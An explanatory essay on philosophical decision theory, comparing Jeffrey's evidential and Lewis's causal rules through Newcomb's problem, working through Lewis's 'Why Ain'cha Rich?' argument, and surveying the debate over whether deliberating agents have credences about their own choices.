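# Deciding when your own choice is evidence: Lewis's rule, updateless choice and "Why ain'cha rich?"

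## When a choice is a sign of something it does not cause

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. Its main schools agree about nearly every ordinary decision, but they disagree when an act is evidence about something it cannot change, such as a gene the agent already carries or a prediction somebody has already made. Under Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory, that evidence counts in judging the act, while under David Lewis's 1981 theory it does not. Defenders of newer, "updateless" theories judge whole policies instead of single acts.

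### Credence, value and common causes

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks rain is as likely as heads on a fair coin has a credence of 0.5 in rain, written C(rain) = 0.5. The conditional credence C(S|A) is the credence in S on the supposition that A is true. It equals C(S and A) divided by C(A), so it is defined only if C(A) is above zero. If A is one of the agent's own options, the agent must therefore have a credence above zero that it will take that option. Philosophers disagree over whether someone still deliberating should have such credences about their own options, called act credences, at all.

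Utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. In most of what follows, an extra dollar is worth the same to the agent however many it already has, so utility can be measured in dollars. The expected value of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

The problem arises from the choice of probabilities used to weight outcomes when calculating expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that he will either pass the exam or fail it, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases, so he stays in bed. His mistake is to treat passing as unrelated to studying. He can correct it by weighting the outcomes of each choice by his credences conditional on that choice. Suppose he values passing at 100 and the effort of studying at −10, and his credence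 in passing is 0.8 if he studies and 0.3 if he doesn't. Then studying has an expected value of 80 − 10 = 70, and staying in bed has an expected value of 30.

They also reflect connections other than causal influence. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some reason to expect heads on the next toss, though the first toss does not affect the second. The bias is a common cause of both results, and a common cause can make two things correlated when neither affects the other.

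The philosopher Robert Nozick gives a grimmer example in his reply to readers' letters, published in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and any child of S will die the same way. The gene that causes the disease also inclines people towards scholarly life. T did not have the gene. The man must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic. But choosing graduate school would be evidence that S was his father and that he will die young. Nozick calls the reasoning that he should therefore choose baseball "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career has no effect on who his father is.

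### Newcomb's problem

Nozick had published a harder case of the same kind in 1969, and named it after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a reliable predictor of the agent's choices put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all this.

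| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The details vary between versions. According to the notes in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), both boxes are opaque in Nozick's original, and he gives no figure for the predictor's accuracy, only the agent's "enormous confidence" in it. To close an obvious loophole, he also specified that the predictor leaves the box empty if it foresees that the agent will toss a coin to decide.

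One argument for taking only the single box is that people who do so almost always get a million dollars, while people who take both almost always get a thousand. The argument for taking both relies on dominance, the principle that an act which does better in every possible state of the world is the better act. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and in each column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.

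Gardner's column reports that of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* to try to resolve the puzzle, 89 favored taking one box, 37 favored taking both, and 22 proposed some form of cheating or rejected the set-up. Nozick corrected a common misreading among the one-boxers, who took the dominance argument for an attempt to outwit the predictor. The argument's defenders expect to end up with $1,000 and still think that taking both boxes is best.

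### Jeffrey's rule

Jeffrey's theory, which philosophers call evidential decision theory or EDT, comes down to a single formula:

V(A) = Σ C(S|A) · V(A and S)

V(A) is the value that the agent would expect on learning that it does A. For each state S that the world might be in, the agent has a credence in S given that it does A. V(A) is the sum, over all these states, of that credence times the value of doing A in S. The rule is to choose the act with the highest V.

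Let R be the predictor's accuracy. More exactly, R is the agent's credence that the prediction is correct, on the supposition that it takes one box and equally on the supposition that it takes both. Then:

V(one box) = R × 1,000,000

V(two boxes) = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

At R = 0.9 the figures are $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two. At R = 0.99 they are $990,000 and $11,000. Setting the two expressions equal gives 2,000,000 × R = 1,001,000, so the one-box figure is higher whenever R exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss.

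Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, also worked out the threshold for an agent who trusts the predictor more about one choice than about the other. Taking one box has the higher V exactly when the average of the agent's two conditional credences in a correct prediction is greater than (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If r is 0.001, the threshold is again 0.5005. If the agent values a further million less than a thousand times as much as a first thousand, r is larger and the threshold rises, but even an r of 0.1 raises it only to 0.55.

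This is an average of two conditional credences, not an overall success rate, and the difference matters. If nine people in ten take one box, a predictor who expects everybody to do so will be right 90% of the time. But it will be right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so the average is only 0.5, which falls short. The million is there for everyone, so the choice is no sign of whether it is there, and by Jeffrey's rule the agent should take both boxes.

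Because the threshold is so low, Lewis thought that Newcomb's problem was much less exotic than it looks. It requires only that the million depend on some process that tends to match the agent's choice and that the agent cannot affect. The process need not come before the choice or involve anyone making a prediction. Running a copy of the agent would be one such process. Another person in the same predicament is a poorer copy, but possibly a good enough one. Suppose two people sit in separate rooms, each free to take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the *other* leaves the thousand alone. The payoffs are those of the table above. They are also those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. Lewis remarked that such dilemmas are "deplorably common in real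 life", but he did not claim that every one of them raises the puzzle. Two players who think nothing alike, or who choose at random, may fall below the threshold, and then both rules favour taking the thousand.

### Lewis's rule

Lewis wrote as a critic of Jeffrey's formula, which he admired for its simplicity. In *Causal decision theory* (1981) he argued that cases like Newcomb's show that a theory of rational choice needs causal distinctions, and he offered his own version of such a theory, known as CDT:

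U(A) = Σ C(K) · V(A and K)

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, which fully specifies how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present acts. The agent does not know which K is true, so it works out how well A would do under each and averages the results, weighted by its credence in each K. The rule is to choose the act with the highest U.

Three dependency hypotheses are enough for the student's case: he would pass either way (credence 0.3), he would pass only if he studied (0.5), or he would fail either way (0.2). He passes under the first two if he studies, but only under the first if he stays in bed, so U(study) = 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 and U(stay in bed) = 0.3 × 100 = 30. Jeffrey's formula gave the same figures. Lewis's rule can account for the influence of studying because each hypothesis specifies how the result depends on what the student does.

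The difference between the rules is clearest when both use the same hypotheses. As the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Jeffrey's V is the same however one divides up the possibilities, so one can write it as V(A) = Σ C(K|A) · V(A and K). This differs from Lewis's formula in one term. Jeffrey weights each hypothesis by the agent's credence in it conditional on doing A, while Lewis uses the agent's current credence in it, whatever the act. If doing A is no evidence about which K is true, C(K|A) equals C(K) and the rules agree.

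In Newcomb's problem A is such evidence. There are two dependency hypotheses to consider: the million is in the box whatever the agent does, or the box is empty whatever the agent does. Write p for the agent's credence that the million is there. Then:

U(one box) = p × 1,000,000

U(two boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two boxes lead by exactly 1,000 at every value of p, and R appears nowhere. It does have a say in what p is. An agent that gives itself a 0.1 chance of taking one box, and faces a predictor with R = 0.99, should think that the million is there with credence 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108. Its two options then have a U of $108,000 and $109,000. If it becomes 0.9 confident that it will take one box, the same sum gives 0.892, and the options rise to $892,000 and $893,000. Everything moves with the agent's opinion of itself except the gap. (In other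 problems the gap moves too, and then Lewis's rule can favour one act at one moment and the other act the next.)

Lewis's formula is easy to misapply. Suppose someone divides the possibilities in Newcomb's problem into "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with credences R and 1 − R, and treats these as dependency hypotheses. For R = 0.9, the formula then gives $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, the same figures as Jeffrey's. But these are not dependency hypotheses, because the agent's choice affects whether the prediction is right. If the million is in the box, taking that box alone makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis allowed only partitions into dependency hypotheses because he saw that a sum with unconditional weights depends on how the possibilities are divided.

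What "depends causally" means here is also open to question. Lewis spelled out each K as a set of conditionals, one for every act open to the agent, about what the chances would be if the agent did it. Gallow points out that such conditionals can be read in two ways. Suppose the predictor is perfect and someone has just taken both boxes and found $1,000. We can say that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would be a millionaire. We can also say that she would have gone home with nothing, because the box was empty. Many people can hear both as true. Lewis's rule needs the second reading, which holds everything fixed except her choice and whatever her choice influences. A one-boxer may ask why that reading should govern choice, and the arithmetic does not settle that question.

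### Managing the news

Lewis complains in his opening paragraph that Jeffrey's theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" in Newcomb problems. The agent picks its act to get good news about matters it cannot control.

Nozick's would-be academic is an example. Suppose a long life is worth 1,000 to him and the academic career an extra 10, and his credence that he has the gene is 0.8 conditional on becoming an academic and 0.2 conditional on playing baseball. Then V(academic) = 0.2 × 1,000 + 10 = 210, while V(baseball) = 0.8 × 1,000 = 800. By Jeffrey's rule, he should give up the career he prefers, and all he gets in return is encouraging evidence about who his father is. By Lewis's rule, the academic career is better by 10, whatever he believes about his father.

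An evidentialist can accept Lewis's description and deny that it describes anything irrational. The agent wants a million dollars, and it ought to expect a million if it takes one box and a thousand if it takes two. Lewis grants in the 1979 paper that people who decline the thousand are justified in believing that they will probably get the million. If V measures how glad the agent should be to learn that it has done something, then an agent that chooses an act with lower V gives itself worse news, and the evidentialist can fairly ask what it gains by that. The causal theorist replies that it gains a thousand dollars. Nozick imagined that the far side of the second box is glass and that somebody has been staring into it for a week, and he did not think this changed the decision. An onlooker who knows what is in the box and wishes the agent well will want it to take both, whether the box is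 full or empty. The evidentialist can answer that the agent doesn't know what the onlooker knows and has to choose on the evidence it has, which includes its own act.

The medical case is not quite decisive against Jeffrey's rule, for two reasons. First, a man who already notices his scholarly leanings has had the bad news before he chooses, and his choice may add nothing to it. C(gene|academic) and C(gene|baseball) are then equal, and Jeffrey's rule also recommends graduate school. Second, Nozick himself warned against settling a hard case by pointing to an easy one that resembles it, since whatever makes the one hard might also be a reason to decide it differently. He applied the same warning to the other side, where one of his correspondents held that Newcomb's problem is equivalent to a game in which the human moves first and in the open. Taking one box would obviously be right in that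 game, but there the move influences what goes into the box, and the correspondent needed to explain why this difference does not matter.

Gallow's *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news* distinguishes two kinds of news that an act can give. It can be a sign that the world is already good, or a sign that the act itself is in a position to improve the world. In his view, news that the world is good is no reason to do anything. The distinction does not change the causal theorist's answer to Newcomb's problem, because taking the second box adds $1,000 in either state, so neither act is a sign that the box would add more or less. The distinction could matter where the choice is evidence about how much an act would improve the world, or whether it would make it worse instead.

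Lewis conceded that many philosophers understand the issues very well and still disagree with him about which choice is rational. The usual argument for taking one box is that one-boxers end up richer, and the usual reply is that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality.

### From acts to policies

Causal theorists can partly agree with the other side. If someone expects to face the predictor next year and can train herself now to be the sort of person who takes one box, she has a causal reason to do so, because the training will influence the prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate that disposition but still irrational to take one box when she faces the predictor.

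Updateless decision theory (UDT) removes the split. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each observation the agent might make. According to UDT, an agent should rank policies using the credences it held before it observed anything, then follow the best one, even if it has since learned something that makes the assigned act look like a bad choice.

A person facing the boxes has to decide even though philosophers haven't settled this question. Before she chooses, she can see that each option would be evidence about what is in the opaque box. Should she count that evidence, set it aside, or ask what she would have wanted herself to do before she knew anything about her situation?

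## Lewis's answer to "Why ain'cha rich?"

The usual argument for counting your choice as evidence is that people who do so end up richer. Lewis took up that argument on behalf of the two-boxers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, a four-page paper of 1981 based on a conference talk. He considers whether the one-boxers' wealth counts against two-boxing, and whether the two-boxers' reply should satisfy their opponents, and concludes that "it's a standoff". The paper is not a refutation of Jeffrey's theory, though it is easily mistaken for one because Lewis attacked the theory in print the same year. That attack is in *Causal decision theory*, where he says that Jeffrey's theory is "not quite right" and gives the wrong answer in Newcomb problems.

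People also confuse the two papers' complaints, which Plommer separates in a comment on the forum LessWrong. One is that one-boxers end up richer because the set-up rewards them in advance for being the kind of people who take one box. The other is a further claim that their choice is irrational because it amounts to managing the news.

### The taunt and the reply

One-boxers taunt two-boxers with "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" They have millions while two-boxers have thousands, and they think this shows that two-boxers irrationally turned down a million. Lewis replies that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to be had by the time they chose.

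Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a 2021 blog post that borrows Lewis's title, explains the reply by comparing the options each person had. A one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 would have left with nothing by taking one box. Schwarz imagines a dinner where he offers a five-star menu to everyone with a record of endorsing causal decision theory, and a choice of rotten rat meat or stale bread to everyone with a record of endorsing evidential decision theory. The causal theorists eat better, but nobody would take that as support for their theory.

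Lewis borrows his moral from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who published a version of causal decision theory in 1978. They wrote that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded" and rationality will not. Lewis changes one word, saying that the predictor *pre-rewards* irrationality, so that nobody thinks the choice causes the money.

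The moral as stated does not specify which choice is irrational, but Lewis regrets to say that it still appears to be "one more piece of two-boxist doctrine" that one-boxers can consistently deny, rather than common ground. If everyone agreed that a skilled predictor can make rational people poor, whatever rationality turns out to be, then the two-boxers' poverty would be no sign that they had chosen badly. At any rate, Lewis adds, the obvious argument that the moral is common ground fails.

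### The impossible predictor

The obvious way to convince one-boxers that irrationality can be rewarded is to describe a predictor who rewards what they consider irrational. Lewis calls a choice V-rational if it has the highest V, as Jeffrey's rule requires, and U-rational if it has the highest U, as his own rule requires. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor leaves a million if and only if he predicts the U-irrational choice, which is to take one box. Now suppose he announces that he will instead leave a million if and only if he predicts the *V-irrational* choice, so that he leaves no million if neither choice is V-irrational. He predicts as well as ever, and the agent is certain, or nearly certain, that his prediction is correct. It seems that V-irrational people will now get rich and that one-boxers will have to accept that irrationality can be rewarded.

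Lewis argues that nobody could face this problem, because the description contradicts itself. Let M be the proposition that the million is in the box, A1 that the agent takes one box, and A2 that she takes both. Count the million as 1 and the thousand as 0.001. Then:

V(A1) = C(M|A1)

V(A2) = C(M|A2) + 0.001

Taking one box is V-irrational exactly when the first figure is lower than the second. Lewis derives a contradiction from each of the three possibilities.

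Suppose that C(M|A1) < C(M|A2) + 0.001. Taking one box is then V-irrational, so the predictor rewards it. The agent knows the predictor's policy and trusts his predictions, so she must be nearly certain of a million if she takes one box and nearly certain of an empty box if she takes both. If her credences in the million are 0.99 and 0.01 respectively, the inequality becomes 0.99 < 0.011, which is false by a wide margin. Taking one box is therefore V-rational, which contradicts the supposition.

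Suppose instead that C(M|A1) > C(M|A2) + 0.001. Taking both boxes is then V-irrational and earns the million. This reverses her credences, so C(M|A1), her credence that she gets the million if she takes one box, is 0.01, and C(M|A2), her credence that she gets it if she takes both, is 0.99. The supposition therefore fails, because it requires 0.01 to be greater than 0.991.

If C(M|A1) = C(M|A2) + 0.001, the choices tie, neither is V-irrational, and the predictor leaves no million. In a tie he leaves the box empty whatever he predicts, so even a mistaken prediction could not put a million there. If the agent fully trusts the announcement and knows that the choices tie, both credences are therefore exactly 0. Credences that were only close to 0 could still differ by 0.001, but two credences of 0 cannot, which contradicts the equation.

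The predictor's announcement affects what Jeffrey's rule recommends, because convincing the agent that a certain choice comes with a million gives that choice the higher V. Lewis concludes that the predictor cannot carry out his plan, since he would have to make the same choice both V-rational and V-irrational.

The usual predictor does not have this difficulty, because his announcement does not affect which choice is U-rational. It may change the agent's credence that the million is there, but whatever that credence is, U is higher for taking both boxes than for taking one, by the value of the thousand. Taking one box remains U-irrational however confident the agent is that people who do it find a million, so the predictor can reward that choice in advance and tell everyone what he is doing.

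This depends on the reward coming in advance. Suppose someone promises to pay a million after the agent chooses, if the choice was U-irrational. If taking one box is U-irrational, it causes a payment of a million. Its U is then 1, against 0.001 for taking both, so it is U-rational. Taking both boxes can't be U-irrational either, since it would then cause a payment of a million on top of the thousand. Nor can the two choices tie, because there would be no million either way and the thousand would break the tie. So this promise is as impossible as the one in Lewis's story. Under Lewis's rule, a reward counts in favour of a choice if it depends causally on that choice, whereas under Jeffrey's rule the choice need only be good evidence of the reward.

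One-boxers can therefore reject Gibbard and Harper's moral without contradicting themselves. By their standard, if an agent expects only one choice to come with a million, that expectation makes the choice rational. Someone who follows Jeffrey's rule can be poor through bad luck, or because she was wrong about the predictor, but "V-irrationality cannot be richly pre-rewarded, unless by surprise." Lewis admits that two-boxers can't claim to be surprised: "We knew what to expect." The two sides can still disagree about whether the one-boxers' millions prove anything.

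Schwarz reaches a similar verdict from the statistics. Both sides agree on comparing people who faced the same choice, but they disagree about what makes a choice the same. Schwarz, a two-boxer, would compare only people whose opaque boxes had the same contents, and among them two-boxers do better by $1,000. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whose book Schwarz is discussing, would compare people who had the same information when they chose, and among them one-boxers do better. Schwarz concedes that he has no argument for his grouping that doesn't beg the question, and he thinks Ahmed has none either. Others have since tried to settle the dispute. In *Riches and Rationality*, for example, Gallow has his two-boxer conclude that rationality shows in the wealth people create, not in the wealth they end up with.

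### An agent who is sure she will be rational

Lewis ends with an objection raised in discussion. Perhaps the new problem is possible after all, and an agent who faces it reasons like this: "I am going to do the V-rational thing. The predictor will have foreseen that, so there is almost certainly no million for me. In that case the V-rational thing is to take both boxes and get my thousand, so that is what I'll do."

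If this is right, the new problem falls under the first of the three cases, in which taking one box is V-irrational. Lewis derived a contradiction there by arguing that C(M|A1) must be close to 1. But this agent is certain that she won't take one box, so C(A1) = 0. C(M|A1) is then undefined and can't be used to derive the contradiction. One-boxers would then have to admit that, on their own view, a predictor can richly reward irrationality without surprising anyone.

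Lewis replies that an agent who is still deliberating is not yet sure what she will do. If she is sure that she will take both boxes, so that C(A1) = 0 and C(A2) = 1, taking one box no longer has a V to compare with the V of taking both, and the distinction between V-rational and V-irrational choices no longer applies.

Lewis then asks what could keep her unsure of what she will do. Someone who knows her credences, her utilities and the standard she will conform to can work out what she will do. She is then already sure of it "implicitly", even if she hasn't done the working. A deliberating agent must therefore be uncertain about at least one of the three. In this case Lewis finds it most plausible that she is uncertain about the standard. She knows which choice Jeffrey's rule recommends, but she isn't certain that she will make it. It is therefore a mistake to assume, as in the objection,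 that she is still deliberating and already certain that she will do the V-rational thing.

*Decision Theory Without Luminosity* contains a closely related principle. Suppose an agent is certain of her credences, her utilities and her available acts, and certain which acts are rational given any such combination. If she is coherent, she is also certain which of her acts are rational. Lewis needs a further step from "this act is rational" to "this is what I will do", and his agent does not take that step with certainty. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, goes further than Lewis and holds that a deliberating agent should have no credences about her own options.

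The contradiction returns even if the agent gives herself only a one in a thousand chance of taking one box, provided that she also trusts the predictor to foresee that choice. For example, if C(A1) = 0.001 and C(M and A1) = 0.00099, then C(M|A1) = 0.99. Lewis says only that the agent is convinced, or close to convinced, that the prediction is correct, which doesn't guarantee this trust. An agent who gives herself a 0.999 chance of taking both boxes could be 99.9% confident in the prediction just because she expects the predictor to say "both" every time. If she supposed that she would take one box, she would think that he had failed to foresee it and left no million. C(M|A1) and C(M|A2) would both be 0, taking one box would be V-irrational, and there would be no contradiction. This doesn't rescue the objection, because a predictor who misses every irrational choice isn't rewarding irrationality.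 But it shows that Lewis needs the agent to trust the predictor on the supposition of each choice, and not merely overall.

His preference for uncertainty about the standard matters even more because his proof does not work for every kind of uncertainty on his list. An agent might be certain that she will do the V-rational thing and that the predictor is right, but unable to fully tell what her own credences are. She doesn't know which choice is V-rational, but her credence that she will take both boxes is 0.9. If she supposes that she takes one box, she must conclude that this was the V-rational choice, that the predictor foresaw a V-rational choice, and that he left no million. The same reasoning leaves her without a million if she supposes that she takes both boxes. Her credence that the million is there is therefore 0 conditional on either choice, so the V of one box is 0 and the V of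 two boxes is 0.001. Taking one box is V-irrational and C(A1) is 0.1, yet the case contains no contradiction.

The proof fails for this agent at the step from "taking one box is V-irrational" to "she expects a million if she takes one box". That step holds only if she *knows* that taking one box is V-irrational. She may soon learn this. Once she notices that both her credences are 0, she prefers taking both boxes for the extra thousand, becomes certain that she will take them, and by Lewis's account has finished deliberating. But she will have reached that decision by Jeffrey's rule, and after receiving her $1,000 she can still complain that the riches were reserved for the V-irrational.

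So Lewis has shown that the new problem is impossible for agents who know their own credences and utilities, but it is doubtful that he has shown more. That restriction would suit some evidentialists. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes Ellery Eells's claim that evidential decision theory gives correct prescriptions to an agent who appropriately monitors her own deliberation, for example by knowing what she believes and wants. But most people don't know themselves that well, and *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* calls perfect self-knowledge "too lovely to be easy, let alone guaranteed".

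The standoff survives because it never depended on an impossibility proof. The two-boxer in Newcomb's problem knowingly turns down a choice that she expects to bring a million, whereas the agent who can't read her own credences doesn't expect a million from either choice. One-boxers can therefore accept that V-rational people sometimes end up poor in situations like hers and still hold that a person should take the million when she can see which choice goes with it.

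### What the two-boxers knew

Lewis's reply seems hard to reconcile with his remark that two-boxers "knew what to expect". If they knew while choosing that they would leave with a thousand, they must have known that they would take both boxes, so on his account they were no longer deliberating.

The remark causes no trouble if it is conditional: two-boxers knew that they would find a thousand if they took both boxes and a million if they took one. That requires C(M|A2) to be close to 0 and C(M|A1) to be close to 1. It allows them any credences about which choice they would make, as long as neither is 0. This reading also suits the passage, because the surprise Lewis is discussing would be about which choice the predictor rewards, and two-boxers knew that from the start.

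A stronger reading is also possible if "knew" means "were nearly sure". With a predictor who is 99% reliable about each choice, an agent's credence in the million is 0.01 + 0.98 × C(A1). To be 98% confident that the opaque box is empty, she must put her chance of taking one box at about 0.01. She is then nearly certain that she will take both boxes, but Lewis's reply excludes only complete certainty, so the only reading he has to give up is the one on which two-boxers were certain of their thousand before they had finished deciding.

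This limits Lewis's answer to the taunt. After the choice, a two-boxer can look into the empty box and say that the million was never there. While she is deliberating, she can't be certain of that, because she can't be certain that she will take both boxes. So she can't rely on the thought that she was going to be poor anyway, and needs the dominance argument, which applies whether the box is full or empty.

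The demand for uncertainty doesn't depend on V, so it also applies to users of Lewis's own rule. In Newcomb's problem it may even be harder for them to meet. A follower of Jeffrey's rule needs to know at least that her credence in a correct prediction is above 0.5005. A follower of Lewis's rule doesn't need to know how likely she thinks the million is, because his rule ranks taking both boxes higher whatever that probability is. If she is sure that her choice can't affect the contents of the box, that she wants the money and that she will follow the rule, then she is implicitly sure that she will take both boxes. By Lewis's account she then has nothing left to deliberate about. To count as deliberating, she has to doubt one of those things, most likely that she will stick to the rule with a million dollars apparently at stake.

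Certainty causes fewer problems for her calculation, though. Suppose she is certain to take both boxes and has a credence of 0.01 that the predictor wrongly expected her to take one. Jeffrey's formula gives no figure for taking one box, because it would require dividing by zero. Lewis's formula weights the two possible states of the box by her unconditional credences, which are still 0.01 and 0.99, and gives $10,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. This works because the choice and the contents of the box together fix the payoff. If they didn't, V(A and K) would be an average over the act's possible outcomes, weighted by her credences conditional on the act. For an act she is certain not to take, Lewis's formula would then also require dividing by zero.

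## Whether to give probabilities to your own options

Lewis assumed that a deliberating agent is not yet certain what she will do. Some philosophers go further and hold that she should have no credence about it at all, not even 0.5. Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. If he is right, an agent facing the two boxes may lack some of the probabilities she needs to apply the rules for choosing.

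The view covers only the options she is choosing between now. At noon she may think she is 50% likely to order red wine with dinner. When she opens the wine list at seven and starts to deliberate, she should drop that credence. Her friends at the table may keep their credences about what she will order, and she may still have credences about what she will order next week. She may even be sure that she will order some wine, as long as she has no credence about which.

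Wolfgang Spohn (1977) thought that probably anyone would find it absurd for people to have probabilities for things under their own control. Hájek (2016) quotes this remark in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* and replies that he does not find it absurd.

### Betting on your own choice

One argument for the view starts from a common way of measuring credence. Suppose a bet pays $200 if it rains, and someone is equally willing to buy or sell it for $90. Her betting rate for rain is 90/200 = 0.45, and many theorists take that rate to be her credence. Only the ratio matters, so she should also think $45 is a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if it rains.

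Spohn argued that this method breaks down when the bet is on the agent's own choice. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs the argument with figures that fit the wine example. Suppose white wine is worth $4 more to the agent than red, and somebody offers her, for $10, a bet that pays $15 if she orders red. If she buys the bet and orders red, she gains $5, which more than makes up for the worse wine, so she should do both. If the bet instead costs $4 and pays $6, the ratio of cost to payout is still two-thirds, but she should turn it down because she would gain only $2. Yet she should accept a bet that costs $95 and pays $100, although the odds are far worse, because she would again gain $5. Her willingness to bet depends on the gain, not the odds, so she has no betting rate for ordering red. If credences are betting rates, she also has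 no credence that she will order red.

Levi reaches the same conclusion by considering a bet on the option she prefers. Suppose the bet pays $10 if she orders white, and costs $9. She now has four options, whose values to her in dollars are:

| | Order white | Order red |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the bet | 5 | −9 |
| Refuse the bet | 4 | 0 |

At any price below $10, her best option is to buy the bet and order white, and even at $10 she loses nothing by doing so. Her betting rate for white is therefore 1. If her credence is also 1, she is certain that she will order white. But Levi holds that an act is open to an agent only if she has not ruled out doing it, so red is no longer open to her. The same reasoning would remove every irrational option from every decision, and a rule for choosing would have nothing left to exclude. Levi avoids this result by denying that she should have credences about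 her own options.

Rabinowicz objects that being willing to buy the bet *and order white* differs from being willing to buy the bet. If she is only 80% confident that she will order white, the bet is worth $8 to her, and she should not pay $9 for it. He compares her to a driver behind a slow vehicle who is willing to change lanes and accelerate but won't accelerate if he might fail to change lanes.

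Levi replied in 2007 that this changes the example. The agent is choosing among all four combinations, and each counts as an option only if it will happen if she chooses it. If she doubts that she would order white after buying the bet, then buying the bet and ordering white is not one of her options. She could assess the bet on its own only if the wine were not up to her, and then she would be predicting the wine rather than deliberating about it.

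This is a good answer to the point about combinations, but it only tells us which bets she should accept. To draw conclusions about her credences, Levi has to equate credence with betting rate, and he says he always meant his conclusion to depend on that. Rabinowicz accepts that an agent has no ordinary betting rate for her current options, and infers that an agent can have a credence without a matching betting rate. Hájek has an example that supports him. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he had placed a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, his confidence would drop sharply, because he would lie awake worrying about the money. The bet is a poor measure of his credence because it interferes with what he is betting on, and it would be strange to infer that on an ordinary night he has no credence about falling asleep.

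Hájek also denies that certainty about being rational would rule out the irrational options. An agent may be certain that she will choose rationally and still need time to work out which option is rational. Until she does, the others remain possible as far as she knows. He also doesn't think that rational agents must be certain of their own rationality. And if two wines are equally good and she decides to choose between them by tossing a fair coin, a credence of 0.5 in choosing each seems required.

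Rabinowicz describes a way to measure an act credence by betting. The agent agrees on a price for a bet that pays $10 if she orders red, but somebody else will decide whether she buys or sells it, and she has no idea which. If her credence in ordering red is 0.6, $6 is a fair price on either side. At $7 she would expect to lose $1 as the buyer, so an agent who guards against the worst case will refuse. Because she can't tell which side she will be on, the agreement gives her no new motive to order red or avoid it. Rabinowicz admits that this would hardly ever work in practice, since the slightest hint about her side would give her such a motive.

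### Whether act credences have any use

Spohn also gave a simpler argument. An agent chooses the act she likes best, and how much she likes it depends on what she thinks would result from it and how much she wants those results, not on her credence that she will perform it. Levi agrees, and his rejoinder relies heavily on this point. He allows that an agent could have act credences while deliberating without contradicting herself, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" because she must not use them to calculate expected values.

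Rabinowicz replies that an agent shouldn't discard a credence just because it is useless. The agent had evidence at noon about what she would order, and opening the wine list did not undermine it. He also suggests that act credences have uses. An agent can save effort by giving little thought to an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose. Act credences can also explain why some decisions never seem to settle, as in Death in Damascus, where leaning towards either act is evidence that the other would be better.

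Giving up act credences means giving up other credences too. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. His credence that she will worry must then equal his credence that he will go to Iraq, so he can't have the first without the second. He makes the same point about a twin who he believes will choose as he does, and notes that a mere correlation is enough to raise the problem. An agent in Newcomb's problem would therefore have no credence about whether the million is in the box, although the predictor settled that before she began to deliberate.

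In a 2002 reply to Levi, the causal decision theorist James Joyce accepts much of Spohn's premise but rejects the conclusion. He says that "I am likely to do this, so I should do it" is always bad reasoning, but he thinks agents need beliefs about their acts to understand how those acts come about. To see an act as under her control, an agent must be confident that she will perform it if she decides to, and Joyce argues that she can't have that conditional credence without also having credences about the decision and the act. As she deliberates, her confidence that she will decide on an act rises and falls with how good the act looks. This would be wishful thinking if her belief were about the weather, but Joyce thinks it is legitimate here because beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling, so becoming more confident gives her evidence for being more confident.

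The step from conditional to unconditional credences is doubtful. Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 defined degrees of belief by the gambles an agent would choose, thought an agent could clearly have a degree of belief in p given q without having a definite degree of belief in q. But Joyce's larger claim, that an act credence can help explain a choice without justifying it, does not depend on that step, and Spohn's argument does not count against it.

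### What "credence" and "deliberation" mean

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that the disagreement between Joyce and Levi is largely verbal. For Joyce, intending to do something partly consists in believing you will do it, so an agent who is forming an intention is already revising her credence that she will act on it. Ramsey and Levi reserve "belief" for what the agent thinks once she has formed the intention. All three agree that she does not decide what to do by weighing evidence about what she is likely to do.

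The answer also depends on what counts as the agent. Liu and Price imagine a person whose phone keeps a running estimate of what she will do, based on data such as her purchases and restaurant bookings. If the phone counts as part of the agent, then the agent has credences about her own acts while she deliberates; otherwise, she may have none.

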